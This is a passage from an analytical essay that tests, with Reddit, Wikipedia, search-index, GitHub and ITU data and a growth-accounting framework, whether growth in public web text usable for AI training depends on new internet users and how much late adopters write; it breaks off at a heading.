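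To test whether text follows this kind of path, Villalobos and colleagues fitted three curves to the number of posts submitted to Reddit each month. An exponential, which grows by the same percentage every year, could not reproduce the slowdown in Reddit's growth. A sigmoid levels off completely, but Reddit was still growing. An exponential multiplied by a sigmoid fitted best, especially in the most recent years. This product has the same form as the model, with the exponential in place of population and the sigmoid in place of penetration.

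However, the product was almost certain to fit better than a plain sigmoid or a plain exponential. It becomes a sigmoid if the exponential's growth rate is zero, and it comes arbitrarily close to an exponential if the sigmoid's midpoint is far enough in the future. Because it includes both curves as special cases, it can always fit the same data at least as well as either of them. Forecasting later months from earlier ones would have been a harder test.

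The curve may also describe the adoption of Reddit rather than of the internet. Reddit opened in 2005, and its growth slowed as it reached its audience, which would produce an S-curve even if the number of internet users had never changed. The speed of its growth suggests that this is what happened. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, the site passed 1 million comments a day in August 2013 and reached 5 million in April 2019, a rise of about 33 percent a year. The number of internet users grew by 8 or 9 percent a year over that period. The published curve for penetration can never grow faster than 15 percent a year, and population growth adds only 1 or 2 percentage points to that. A sigmoid and exponential that fit Reddit's history therefore cannot be the ones that describe the world's internet users.

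Reddit's yearly reviews show the same gap. The 2019 figures come from Thubron (2019), *Reddit's year in review highlights top posts, topics, and communities*, the 2020 and 2021 figures from Social Media Today, and the 2022 figures from Morris. The last column adds about 1 percent for population growth to the ITU's growth in penetration.

| Year | Posts | Growth | Comments | Growth | Growth in internet users |
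|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 199 million | | 1.7 billion | 37% | 10% |
| 2020 | 303 million | 52% | 2.0 billion | 19% | 13% |
| 2021 | 366 million | 19% | 2.3 billion | 12% | 7% |
| 2022 | 430 million | 14% | 2.5 billion | 7% | 6% |

Some of the totals cover only ten or eleven months, and Social Media Today warns that Reddit picks different periods and measures from year to year. These inconsistencies alone can't explain differences this large. In 2020 the number of daily Reddit users rose by 44 percent, more than three times as fast as the number of internet users. Posts rose by 52 percent, much closer to the growth in Reddit's audience than to the growth in internet users.

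More people on Reddit meant more posts, which offers some support for the idea behind the model. But this doesn't support applying the idea to the whole web, because many of the people who joined Reddit in 2020 were already online and may have written less elsewhere as a result. A proper test of the model would need text from enough sites that such moves cancel out.

Reddit's growth has since slowed to about the same rate as the internet's. The *Arctic Shift Reddit Archive*, a public copy of the site's contents, holds 477 million posts from 2024 and 494 million from 2025, an increase of 3.5 percent. The number of internet users grew by a little over 4 percent in 2025. The model predicts similar rates once a site has finished spreading among the people already online, although a match in a single year could be a coincidence.

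### A separate range for the indexed web

Villalobos and colleagues use a different formula for the public web. They multiply the number of indexed pages by the average amount of text per page, which gives 510 trillion tokens for 2024, and assume that this stock grows at a constant rate of between 0 and 10 percent a year. At 0 percent, the stock would still be 510 trillion tokens in 2032, and at 10 percent it would be about 1,090 trillion.

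They have no direct measurement of the growth rate, so they estimate it from proxies. Internet traffic was growing by 24 percent a year in 2016, which they take as an upper bound because most traffic comes from people viewing things rather than writing text. The number of internet users was growing by 2 to 4 percent a year. Google's index had stayed about the same size while links kept breaking, so people must have been adding pages about as fast as old ones vanished, which suggests a rate of around 10 percent. They argue against a higher rate because it would mean that the average user was creating many more pages than before, whereas the number of tweets per user had stayed steady and observations for Wikipedia were similar.

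Two of these steps mix up flow and stock. If a tenth of the pages in the index disappear each year and people replace them, new pages equal 10 percent of the stock, but the stock does not grow. The 10 percent is the right figure only for someone who keeps copies of everything, as an archive or a developer with old crawls can.

The argument against double-digit growth has a similar weakness, because a stock can grow by more than 10 percent a year without anyone writing more. In the user model, where output per user never changes, the stock grows by 12 percent in 2016, and growth does not drop below 10 percent until about 2020. The 10 percent limit is still reasonable for the years since 2024, because the stock grows by less than 9 percent a year in the same model.

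Zero seems too low as a lower limit for growth in the amount of text. The average page in Common Crawl grew from about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 to 8,200 in 2021, or nearly 4 percent a year. If pages keep getting longer at that rate, the total amount of text will grow unless the number of pages falls.

### Later estimates

Since the spring of 2024, Epoch AI has given growth rates in the upper half of the range. In April of that year its director, Jaime Sevilla, put the growth of data on the internet at about 7 percent a year, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast*. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, projects that the indexed web will grow by 50 percent by 2030, which is also about 7 percent a year from 2024. Its most generous estimate of training data assumes that the stock doubles by 2030. That would take growth of 12 percent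 a year, a higher rate than the 2024 paper gives as likely. These rates are all for the stock, so they do not conflict with the user model, in which the amount of text added each year grows much more slowly.

The growth model has not changed since June 2024. Epoch AI's September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, raises the estimated growth of training sets from 2.4-fold to 2.7-fold a year. It puts the stock of public human text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens but does not update the estimate of how fast that stock grows. Villalobos and colleagues give the same range in their 2024 summary, with a central figure of 300 trillion. That figure counts only text good enough for training and allows for using it several times.

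## How much of the past growth in text came from new users

According to premise 2, new users supplied much of the past growth in text. Growth accounting can test this, but it requires growth rates for both users and text. The ITU's figures give the growth in users to within a percentage point or two a year, but nobody has measured the growth in text nearly as well.

### Splitting growth into its factors

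Let F stand for the new public text of one year, P for population, p for penetration and q for public text per user, which combines output per user with the public share. Then F = P × p × q. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so between a start year 0 and an end year 1:

ln(F₁ ÷ F₀) = ln(P₁ ÷ P₀) + ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) + ln(q₁ ÷ q₀)

Dividing each term by the number of years and multiplying by 100 gives yearly growth in log points. One log point is almost exactly 1 percent, 10 log points are 10.5 percent, and 100 log points are 172 percent. The part of the growth due to new users is then:

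users' share = (growth of P + growth of p) ÷ growth of F

If the number of users and the amount of text each one writes both double, the amount of new text quadruples. The growth in users then accounts for ln 2 ÷ ln 4, or half, of the growth in text.

A share above 100 percent means the number of users grew faster than the amount of text, so the average user wrote less. The formula counts each new user as writing the average amount for all users. If new users write less than that, the difference shows up as slower growth in q.

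### Users' share in three periods

The table takes internet penetration from the ITU's 2025 edition and population from United Nations estimates. For the last year, it uses the rise in penetration from 74 to 76 percent reported in the 2026 edition, so that revisions between editions do not count as growth. Growth is in log points a year. The last three columns give the share of text growth that growth in users would explain if text had grown by 5, 10 or 20 percent a year.

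| Period | Population | Penetration | Users | Text +5% | Text +10% | Text +20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2015 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 217% | 111% | 58% |
| 2015–2020 | 1.1 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 191% | 98% | 51% |
| 2020–2026 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 96% | 49% | 26% |

In ordinary percentages, the growth in users fell from about 11 percent a year in the first period to just under 5 percent in the third. ITU's *Facts and Figures 2019* (2019), an older edition, gave average growth of 10 percent a year between 2005 and 2019, close to the 10.6 percent in the series used here.

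The share of growth that came from new users therefore depends almost entirely on which growth rate for text is right. If text grew by 5 percent a year from 2005 to 2015, the average user's yearly output fell by 44 percent over the decade. If it grew by 20 percent a year, output per user more than doubled. Either seems possible, since social media gave people more places to write and phones made it more awkward to write at length.

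### Early estimates of the web's size

In August 1998 Alexa Internet, a company that crawled and archived the web, announced that the web was doubling every eight months. The date comes from a news report that Dardailler (1998) forwarded to a mailing list. InternetNews' *1.5 Million Web Pages Born Daily, According to Alexa Internet* reports Alexa's other findings, including 1.5 million new pages a day and a total size of 3 terabytes. Doubling every eight months is growth of 183 percent a year, or 104 log points.

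That rate depends heavily on how big the web already was. At 1.5 million pages a day, the web gains about 365 million pages in eight months, which doubles it only if it started with about that many. *Estimating search engine index size variability* (van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder, 2016) lists the published estimates. One for 1998 is 320 million pages, which fits Alexa's claim. Two statisticians later reworked the same data and got 788 million. If the web was that big, adding 1.5 million pages a day made it grow by only 70 percent a year.

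IndexMundi's *World* reproduces an older ITU series on internet use that goes back to 1990. In that series, penetration rose from 2.0 percent in 1997 to 3.1 percent in 1998. Together with population growth, this means the number of users grew by 44 log points. Growth in users therefore accounted for 43 percent of the web's growth in 1998 based on Alexa's own claim, and 84 percent based on the larger base. Both figures use the same count of new pages.

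Two years later How Much Information?, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to measure all the information the world produced. Its *Internet Summary* put the "surface" web, meaning static public pages, at 2.5 billion documents, up from 1 billion at the start of 2000, with 7.3 million new pages a day. That daily figure, a rare count of pages added rather than total pages, was nearly five times Alexa's. Lyman and Varian repeated the study for 2002 in *How Much Information? 2003*, and Computerworld reported their estimate of 172 terabytes on public web pages, compared with 25 to 50 terabytes for the surface web in the 2000 study.

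| Period | Measure of the web | Web growth (log points a year) | User growth | Users' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Doubling every eight months | 104 | 44 | 43% |
| 1998 | New pages a day, on a base of 788 million | 53 | 44 | 84% |
| 1998–2000 | New pages a day | 79 | 39 | 50% |
| 1999–2005 | Estimated pages in search engines (0.8 to 11.5 billion) | 48 | 24 | 49% |
| 2000–2002 | Bytes on public pages | 62–96 | 24 | 25–38% |

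Most of these rates describe growth in the total number of pages rather than in the number added each year. This matters less for the 1990s than it would today, because when yearly additions have grown at a steady and very fast rate for some years, the total grows at nearly the same rate. A bigger problem is that each row combines numbers from different teams that used different methods. Bytes are also a poor measure of text. The 2000 study estimated that only 40 percent of a page's bytes were text and the rest was formatting code, so page sizes can increase without anyone writing more. Lyman and Varian also revised some of their earlier estimates when they found better data, which makes comparisons between their two editions risky.

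Even a perfect crawler could not count all the pages on the web. Stanford NLP's *Index size and estimation* explains that many servers return a valid page for any address a visitor types, so the number of possible pages is infinite. A calendar that generates a page for every future month adds to the page count without adding new writing.

### The flat size of Google's index

For the years after 2005, the longest series comes from van den Bosch and colleagues, who tracked Google and Bing from March 2006 to January 2015. Search engines don't publish how many pages they hold, but they do show roughly how many pages match a query. The researchers took 531,624 pages from DMOZ, a web directory that people edited by hand, and counted how many contained each of 28 words, from "and" down to rarities such as "reticular". They then sent the words to both search engines every day and scaled up:

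estimated index = matches reported × pages in the sample ÷ sample pages with the word

"Basketball" appears in 5,183 of the sample pages, or about one in 103. If Google reports 400 million matches for it, the index should hold about 41 billion pages. Averaging the estimates from all 28 words reduces the effect of any unusual word. In tests on collections of known size, the method overestimated the size of English Wikipedia by 3.6 percent and that of the *New York Times* by 126 percent.

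The estimates for Google showed no steady growth over nine years. They peaked at 49.4 billion pages in December 2011, fell below 2 billion on one day in November 2014, and returned to 45.7 billion six weeks later. The web itself could not have changed that fast. The researchers checked the companies' announcements and found that 20 of the 24 changes Google had made to its systems coincided with a jump or step in the curve. They acknowledge that the results could mean the indexed web had stopped growing, but mainly conclude that the swings came from the search engines.

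The number of internet users rose about 2.5-fold between 2006 and 2015. If the flat index did measure the size of the web, the number of pages per user would have fallen by 60 percent, which would be strange. The index also counts only the pages it holds at a given time, so its total can stay constant while many new pages are added and old ones drop out.

The history of search engines suggests a simpler explanation for the flat curve, which is that index growth depends on companies' incentives to index more pages. Search Engine Watch's *Search Engine Sizes* (2005) records that after a round of expansion in early 1996, index sizes stayed about the same until September 1997, although the share of people online rose by half in 1997 alone. Sizes then rose sharply when AltaVista and Inktomi began competing to have the most pages. By the time van den Bosch and colleagues began measuring, search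 engines competed on other things, such as fresh results and personalisation.

Villalobos and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Google's index and Common Crawl may both favour pages from English-speaking and Western countries, whereas most of the recent growth in users has happened elsewhere. In that case, the measurements miss much of the text that new users write and understate the growth in text, which makes any estimate of new users' share of that growth too high.

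The length of pages is easier to measure than their number. In Common Crawl, the text on the average page has grown by 2 to 4 percent a year since 2013. If each user had put up a constant number of pages a year and those pages had lengthened by 3 percent a year, new users would have accounted for 76 percent of the growth in text in 2015–2020 and 61 percent since. But the constant number of pages per user is a guess, and the average length in a crawl includes both old and new pages.

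### Comparing 2000 with 2024

The errors matter less over a longer span, because the web grew so much. The 2000 study estimated that the surface web held 10 to 20 terabytes of text. That is 2.5 to 5 trillion tokens at 4 bytes a token, the conversion that Villalobos and colleagues use. They estimate that the indexed web held 510 trillion tokens in 2024. If we use the geometric mean of the earlier range, the stock of text grew about 144-fold in 24 years.

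The stock of text can be compared with the total person-years of internet use, as in the internet population model. On the ITU's figures, that total grew 58-fold, from about 1.2 billion by the end of 2000 to about 67 billion by the end of 2024. If output per user had stayed constant and no text had disappeared, the stock of text would also have grown 58-fold. It grew about two and a half times more than that.

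A steady rise of about 5 log points a year in public text per user would produce the difference. The number of users grew 14-fold over the same years, or 11 log points a year, so the flow of text grew by about 16 log points a year. New users account for 11 of those 16 points, or a little over two thirds.

The uncertainty is large. The 95 percent interval for the indexed web in 2024 runs from 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens. With the low end and the higher figure for 2000, output per user fell by almost 5 log points a year and the users' share is well over 100 percent. With the high end and the lower figure for 2000, output per user rose by nearly 14 log points a year and the share is 45 percent. Allowing for pages that disappear changes the result less. If 5 percent of the stock vanished every year, output per user grew by about 6 log points a year instead of 5, and the users' share drops to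 65 percent.

New users' share of the growth is probably overstated, because the figure for 2000 covers all static public pages, while the figure for 2024 covers only pages that Google indexes, which exclude many it considers poor. Text therefore probably grew more than 144-fold, and more of the growth came from rising output per user. But much of that extra text may be worthless. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite a study that found that a third of web pages were duplicates and 8 percent were spam. A spammer with a script can raise average output per user even if nobody else writes more.

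### English Wikipedia

English Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, so the number of articles and editors is known exactly. Its history does not fit premise 2 well. The table shows when it passed each million articles, with the number of internet users in or near the end year.

| Articles | Period | New articles a year | Internet users at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 million | March 2006 – September 2007 | 670,000 | 1.4 billion |
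| 2 to 3 million | September 2007 – August 2009 | 520,000 | 1.8 billion |
| 3 to 4 million | August 2009 – July 2012 | 340,000 | 2.4 billion |
| 4 to 5 million | July 2012 – November 2015 | 300,000 | 3.0 billion |
| 5 to 6 million | November 2015 – January 2020 | 240,000 | 4.2 billion |
| 6 to 7 million | January 2020 – May 2025 | 190,000 | 6.0 billion |

The number of internet users more than quadrupled after 2007, but the number of new Wikipedia articles per year fell by over 70 percent. The recent rate of new articles is consistent with the 2.6 percent annual growth in Wikipedia's pages that Villalobos and colleagues cite.

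Words held up better than articles, because editors also lengthened existing entries. The copy of English Wikipedia that van den Bosch and colleagues used as a test had 2.1 million articles with an average of 447 words, or about 940 million words, and its article count fits a date around the end of 2007. By 2025 the encyclopedia had roughly 5 billion words, so it had gained some 230 million a year. In 2007, 670,000 new articles at the average length would have come to 300 million words a year. The yearly gain in words thus slipped a little or at best held steady while the number of internet users multiplied. (Net gains understate the work, since editors also replace text.)

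The number of active editors, registered users who make at least five edits in a month, peaked at a little over 50,000 in 2007, fell to around 30,000 by 2014, and later recovered part of the loss. There were about 36 active editors per million internet users in 2007. Even 45,000 editors today would be only 7 per million.

Researchers have looked for the causes of Wikipedia's slowdown mostly within Wikipedia itself. *The Singularity Is Not Near* (Suh, Convertino and colleagues, 2009) argued that the easy subjects had run out and that a growing share of the work went into coordination and disputes. It also found that experienced editors were undoing more of the changes made by occasional contributors. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) put more weight on how newcomers were treated. To cope with vandalism during the boom years, editors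 had built semi-automatic tools that rejected suspicious edits within moments. These tools also rejected edits from many well-meaning beginners, who then left. The rules had also become hard for newer editors to change.

On either account, Wikipedia stopped growing for reasons other than a shortage of people online. The case doesn't carry over to the whole web, because a shortage of subjects limits an encyclopedia more than a forum, where people can discuss the same football club forever. Comparing English Wikipedia with the world's internet users is also somewhat unfair, because about three quarters of Americans were already online in 2007 and most people who have joined since don't have English as their first language. But the number of new articles fell even though the number of English speakers online certainly did not.

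### Why a shared trend proves little

Two series that both rise for years will nearly always look related, so comparing only totals would lead to the opposite conclusion about Wikipedia. From 2007 to 2025, its stock of articles grew 3.5-fold and the number of internet users grew a little over fourfold. Dividing one growth rate by the other suggests that new users explain all of the growth in articles. The world's solar power capacity also rose along with the number of internet users, but no one attributes that growth to new users.

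Other changes raised output over the same period. Publishing a page in the 1990s usually meant renting space on a server and learning some HTML, the code that formats web pages. WordPress, free software for running a blog, removed most of that work after 2003. The same year, Google launched AdSense, which let almost any site owner earn money from advertisements. This gave people a reason to write pages aimed at search queries, including many pages nobody would have written for pleasure. Smartphones then let people post away from a computer and brought hundreds of millions of people online for the first time, so they both raised the number of users and changed output per user.

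Growth accounting divides growth among factors but doesn't show why each factor changed. For example, new users who write nothing can still lead a newspaper or shop to publish more, because their clicks on ads help pay for articles. The accounts record that text as higher output per user, so in this case the new users' calculated share understates their effect. More text can also attract new users, if people go online because there is now something to read in their own language.

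A better test would be whether the flow of new text speeds up and slows down with user growth. User growth peaked in 2020, but the year makes a poor test because pandemic lockdowns also gave people who were already online more time to write. Reddit's posts rose by half in 2020.

### The range the evidence allows

The comparison of 2000 with 2024 is the best guide to 2005–2020 because it covers the whole web and allows for the difference between stock and flow. If public text per user grew by 5 log points a year throughout, new users accounted for 68 percent of the growth in text in 2005–2015 and 65 percent in 2015–2020. If text per user grew as fast as the estimates allow, new users' share was a little over 40 percent in both periods. If it did not grow at all, their share was 100 percent. Premise 2 is therefore probably true for those years, but the evidence is also consistent with most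 of the growth coming from people writing more.

New users have probably accounted for a smaller share of the growth in text since 2020. Their share is 48 percent if output per user grew by the same 5 points, and about a quarter if it grew at the fastest assumed rate. The share falls only because user growth slowed while the assumed growth in output per user did not.

The slowdown in text growth is much better known in log points than as a percentage, because the percentage depends on how fast output per user grew. Growth in users added 10.6 points a year to the growth of text between 2005 and 2015, and 3.8 points a year since 2023, a drop of nearly 7 points. If output per user grew by 5 points a year in both periods, the growth of text slowed from 15.6 to 8.8 points a year, or by 44 percent. If it grew by 14 points a year, the growth of text slowed from 24.6 to 17.8 points, or by 28 percent.

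## Whether people who come online late write as much as earlier users

Premise 3 depends on future newcomers writing about as much as existing users. We can test this by dividing the average newcomer's yearly output by the average for people already online, a ratio we call the newcomer's weight. Newcomers increase the amount of text by roughly this weight times the growth in users. For example, if a newcomer writes 30 percent as much as the average user, 3 percent more users add only about 0.9 percent more text.

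This composition effect looks the same as a change in people's habits in a chart of average output, and separating the two requires data on the same people over time.

### A measured composition effect on Reddit

*Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analysed 1.17 billion Reddit comments and 114 million submissions from October 2007 to December 2014, grouping users into cohorts by the year of their first post. The table gives average comment lengths, apparently in characters.

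| Users who joined in | Length in their first year | Length in 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 198 | 229 | +16% |
| 2009 | 201 | 217 | +8% |
| 2010 | 184 | 204 | +11% |
| 2011 | 167 | 183 | +10% |
| 2012 | 167 | 172 | +3% |
| 2013 | 164 | 165 | +1% |
| All users (2008 and 2014) | 204 | 176 | −14% |

Comments got longer in every cohort, but the average for the whole site fell because later cohorts wrote shorter comments and were much larger. The newest cohort, which joined in 2014, was an exception, with comments that started at an average length of 176, above the three cohorts before it.

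Later cohorts also posted less often, and they did not catch up. Within each cohort, posts per active user rose over the years because light posters left, not because people wrote more as they gained experience. When Barbosa and colleagues split the cohorts by how long people stayed, they found that the heavy posters had posted heavily from the start.

Someone who joined Reddit in 2013 had usually been online for years, so these results are about people who joined a site late, not people who came online late. Enthusiasts tend to find a site first. They may also have been the first to come online, but many people stayed offline because they could not afford internet access, and some of them may be keen writers.

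### A small minority writes most public text

A popular rule of thumb, the "90-9-1 rule", holds that 90 percent of an online community's members only read, 9 percent contribute now and then, and 1 percent write most of the content. Kim and Noh (*Disproportionate Voices*, 2025) trace it to a 2006 article by the web design consultant Jakob Nielsen and note that nobody has tested it rigorously.

Their own data come from Naver News, South Korea's largest news site. Between January 2008 and September 2020, about 6.2 million users left 260 million comments on its most-read articles. The most active 10 percent of commenters wrote 50 percent of the comments, and the least active half wrote 15 percent. This is far less concentrated than the 90-9-1 rule predicts, but it leaves out everyone who never commented. South Korea has about 52 million people, so if each account belonged to a different person,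 88 percent of the population wrote no comments on these articles and roughly 1 percent wrote half of the comments, which fits the rule quite well.

Pew Research Center found in 2019 that, among American adults on Twitter (now X), the top 10 percent of users wrote 80 percent of the tweets. Pew's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* covers a sample of 917 public accounts from June to September 2021. The top quarter of users produced 97 percent of the tweets, and the median user in the other three quarters posted nothing in a typical month. About half of the top group's posts were retweets, which contain no new text. *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?* (2016) reports that fewer than 7 percent of users produced over half the content in a sample of Facebook users from New Orleans and in a larger sample of Twitter users.

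Wikipedia is more extreme than the rule. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that just over 600,000 registered users had edited any language edition in the previous 30 days, or about one internet user in 10,000.

The skew seems to last. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues, 2026) compared successive five-day periods on X, YouTube and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, and found that concentration changed little within each platform. But most of its datasets cover a year or less, which is too short for the user population to change much. Concentration can also fall as a service opens up. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that a few early contributors dominated Community Notes, which lets X users add context to posts, in 2021 and 2022, but that authorship has since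 spread out.

None of this shows that latecomers write less. Suppose one existing user in 100 writes 1,000 pages a year and the rest write nothing, for an average of 10 pages. If one newcomer in 100 writes that much, a newcomer's weight is 1, even though 99 percent of newcomers write nothing. If only three newcomers in 1,000 do, the average is 3 pages and the weight is 0.3. The typical newcomer and the typical existing user write nothing in both cases, so the weight depends on how common heavy writers are among latecomers.

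### Who the writers are

The "participation divide" is researchers' term for the difference between people who publish online and people who only read. An early study, *The Participation Divide* (Hargittai and Walejko, 2008), found that relatively few young adults shared creative work online and that those who did differed systematically from those who didn't.

*The digital production gap* (Schradie, 2011), the largest American study, used 17 surveys of more than 41,000 adults from 2000 to 2008. It examined ten activities, including blogging, building websites and posting in discussion forums, and found a class gap even among people already online. College graduates were 1.5 times as likely to blog as people who had only finished high school, and three times as likely to post a comment or rating, according to *New study finds elite viewpoints dominate online content* (Anwar, 2011). If late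 adopters resemble the less educated group, their weight is between 0.33 and 0.67 relative to graduates, and somewhat higher relative to the average user. The surveys recorded whether people did these things, not how much they wrote, so the gap in the amount of text could be larger or smaller.

In *The AI Gap and Digital Production Inequality*, Schradie argues that the gap won't close by itself, because new tools for publishing keep appearing and people with less money are always behind. But groups that came online late do not always write less. Black Americans, for example, were less likely than white Americans to be online, but those who were online were more likely to blog. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020) reports no consistent pattern in research on the incomes of contributors to Wikipedia and its sister projects, possibly because so many contributors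 are students.

Differences between countries are much larger. Smallbones (2019), in *How many people edit in your favorite language?*, tabulated English Wikipedia's editors for September 2019. The United States had at least 25,401 people who made 5 to 99 edits that month, and India had 5,241. With about 300 million internet users in the United States and roughly 500 million in India, that is about 85 editors per million users in the United States and 10 in India. The count excludes people who edit only in languages such as Hindi or Tamil. Indian editors were also less prolific. For every 100 editors who made 5 to 99 edits, the United States had 7.4 who made 100 or more, and India had 3.6.

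The pattern is similar on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *How Successful Are Open Source Contributions* (2020) groups proposed code changes by the level of human development in the contributor's country. Countries in the lowest group had 58 contributors who made 110 proposals, an average of 1.9 each, while those in the highest had 11,344 contributors who made 36,972, an average of 3.3 each. On both GitHub and Wikipedia, participants in poorer countries do about half as much as those in rich ones, and the rest of the gap arises because far fewer people in poorer countries take part.

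Sub-Saharan Africa is the best guide to future newcomers because so many of the people still offline live there. *How ready is Africa to join the knowledge economy?* (Ojanperä and Sutcliffe, 2017) reports that the region accounted for 0.5 percent of the code on GitHub and 0.7 percent of registered domains. It had around 6 percent of the world's internet users at the time, so on both measures its users produced about a tenth as much as the average user. Domains are the closer measure of web text, although they leave out shops that publish only through a Facebook page. The underlying study found that connectivity mattered for digital content but was not enough without wealth and a capacity for innovation.

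### Skills, phones and literacy

The ITU measures digital skills by asking people what they have done on a device in the last three months. In every country that reported on communication, at least three quarters of internet users had basic communication skills, meaning they had done at least one thing such as making a call, sending a message with an attachment or using a social network. ITU (2025) found that users in poor countries were nearly as likely to have these skills as users in rich ones. Skills in creating digital content vary much more, and are weaker in rural areas and often in low-income countries. Education is the strongest predictor of digital skills in general.

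Even these content figures overstate how many people can publish. ITU's *Facts and Figures 2025* (2025) counts a person as having basic content creation skills if they have done just one activity from a list that includes uploading their own work, but also copying and pasting, making slides and using a spreadsheet formula. However, in the countries that report skills data, women who are online have about the same skills as men. More than half of the people still offline are women, and this result gives no reason to expect them to write less than men once they come online.

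Newcomers seem to start messaging soon after they come online but take longer to begin publishing. They may write about as much in total as the average user while making a far smaller share of it public.

Reliance on phones is part of the reason. Low-income countries have 0.6 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people, compared with 39 in high-income countries. Even if six people shared each line, fewer than 4 percent of the population would have one at home, so nearly everyone else who goes online uses a phone, or a computer at work, at school or in a café. A phone is good enough for writing a comment or a product review, but a 2,000-word guide with links and a table is much harder to write when the keyboard covers half the screen and the writer can't see the draft and the sources side by side. Schradie's results fit this explanation, since control over digital tools accounted for much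 of the class gap.

Illiteracy is a firmer limit on how much people who come online late can write. More than 700 million adults can't read and write a simple sentence, and most of them live in Southern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, as do most of the people who are still offline. Voice messages and video let people who can't write use the internet anyway.

Mobile data use shows a similar gap, but it is a poor measure of writing because most of the traffic is video. ITU puts average mobile traffic in 2026 at 20 gigabytes a month per subscription in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones. A person who writes 110 words a day produces about 20 kilobytes of text a month, less than a hundred-thousandth of 3.4 gigabytes, so a small data plan doesn't stop anyone from writing. The sixfold gap is at most a rough sign that people in poor countries spend less time online.

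### Reasons to expect more from newcomers

Many newcomers are young, and young people post more. In low-income countries, people aged 15 to 24 are 1.9 times as likely to be online as everyone else. Among American Twitter users surveyed by Pew Research Center, 44 percent of high-volume tweeters were under 30, compared with 20 percent of the others. Those shares imply that a user under 30 was about twice as likely to be a high-volume tweeter as an older one. But 86 percent of people aged 15 to 24 worldwide are already online, so most future newcomers will be children or older adults. The children may well write more as they grow up, so their first years online may be a poor guide to how much they eventually write.

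The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, reports that edits per new user have grown 2.1-fold since 2016, but this is weak evidence that newcomers write more than they used to. The figure appears to be all edits divided by new registrations, since edits rose by 37 percent and registrations fell by 36 percent, and 1.37 ÷ 0.64 is about 2.1. Editors who joined long ago make many of those edits.

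The best argument for giving late users a high weight is that whole countries came online late and then wrote a great deal. China is the largest, but it barely appears in data from global platforms. Its government has blocked Wikipedia since 2019, and Chinese readers use Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia with more than twice as many entries as English Wikipedia. Programmers there often use local alternatives to GitHub. Counts from Western platforms can therefore show little text from a late-adopting country even when its people write a lot on other sites.

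The question is easier to test for India. Xu, Zamora and colleagues (2026), in *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits*, counted commits, the saved changes that programmers make to public projects, in every economy except mainland China and Hong Kong. India's share rose from 3.9 percent in 2019 to 9.4 percent in 2025. India had about 15 percent of internet users outside China in 2019 and 19 percent in 2025, though counts of its users differ by 100 million or more. Its users therefore made about a quarter as many commits per person as the average user outside China in 2019, and about half as many in 2025. Commits from sub-Saharan Africa also grew more than fivefold, while the world total grew nearly threefold.

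Developers in India still make far fewer commits on GitHub than those in the United States, with 446 million in 2025 compared with 1.06 billion. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports 21.9 million developers in India and 28 million in the United States, so developers in India again averaged about half as many commits, roughly 20 each compared with 38.

These figures support the claim that a country's output per user can rise quickly, but they are weaker evidence about late adopters. India's programmers are mostly educated people in cities, and many were online long before the villagers who got their first smartphone in 2022, so the national average can double even if the newest users write nothing. Code is also a special case because AI assistants now write much of it and companies abroad pay for it. Encyclopedia writing has not kept pace. Hindi Wikipedia has about 160,000 articles for some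 600 million speakers, although many educated Indians write in English.

### How the weight changes the argument

For public text, 0.3 seems a reasonable central estimate of a newcomer's weight, meaning how much they write relative to an earlier user. The range runs from 0.1, as in sub-Saharan Africa's early figures, to 0.5, as in India's recent ones. These numbers are a judgement from indirect evidence, since code, encyclopedia edits and domains make up only a small part of the web. Premise 3 requires a weight near 1, so it is probably false.

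In the growth accounts, the number of users grew by 10.6 log points a year in 2005–2015 and has grown by 3.8 a year since 2023. The table applies different weights to these rates. It assumes that text grew by 15.6 log points a year in 2005–2015, the central estimate from comparing 2000 with 2024.

| Newcomer's weight | Growth from new users, 2005–2015 | Share of growth in text | Growth from new users since 2023 | Loss |
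|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.6 points | 68% | 3.8 points | 6.8 points |
| 0.5 | 5.4 points | 35% | 1.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 0.3 | 3.3 points | 21% | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 0.1 | 1.1 points | 7% | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |

At a weight of 0.3, slower adoption lowers the yearly growth in text by about 2 percentage points instead of nearly 7. The share of past growth due to new users falls in proportion, from about two thirds to about a fifth, so a low weight also undermines premise 2.

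The table uses the same weight for both periods, which may be wrong. Many of the people who came online between 2005 and 2015 lived in cities in countries such as China and Brazil, and they were richer and better educated than most people who are still offline. If their weight was 0.7 and that of recent newcomers is 0.2, new users added 7.5 points a year then and add 0.8 now. This loss of nearly 7 points is about the same as the loss calculated from the head count alone. But it has already happened, and full saturation could remove only the remaining 0.8 points.

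If the weight is a constant 0.3, the people already online must have raised their own output by about 12 points a year between 2005 and 2015 to produce the growth in the table. The amount of new text would then depend far more on whether they keep writing more each year than on how many new people come online.

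## Whether each user writes more or less than before

According to premise 4, output per user will not rise enough to make up for slower growth in the number of users. To keep the flow of new text growing as fast as it did between 2005 and 2015, output per user would now have to grow by nearly 12 log points a year, compared with an estimated 5 in the past.

Villalobos and colleagues assume that the amount each user writes does not grow, and cite Twitter and Wikipedia in support. Wikipedia is a poor example, because its editors now add far fewer articles a year than in 2007. The Twitter figures come from *Visualizing Twitter's Evolution 2012-2020* by the GDELT Project, which is best known for its database of world news but also kept a long record of Twitter.

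### Tweets per user

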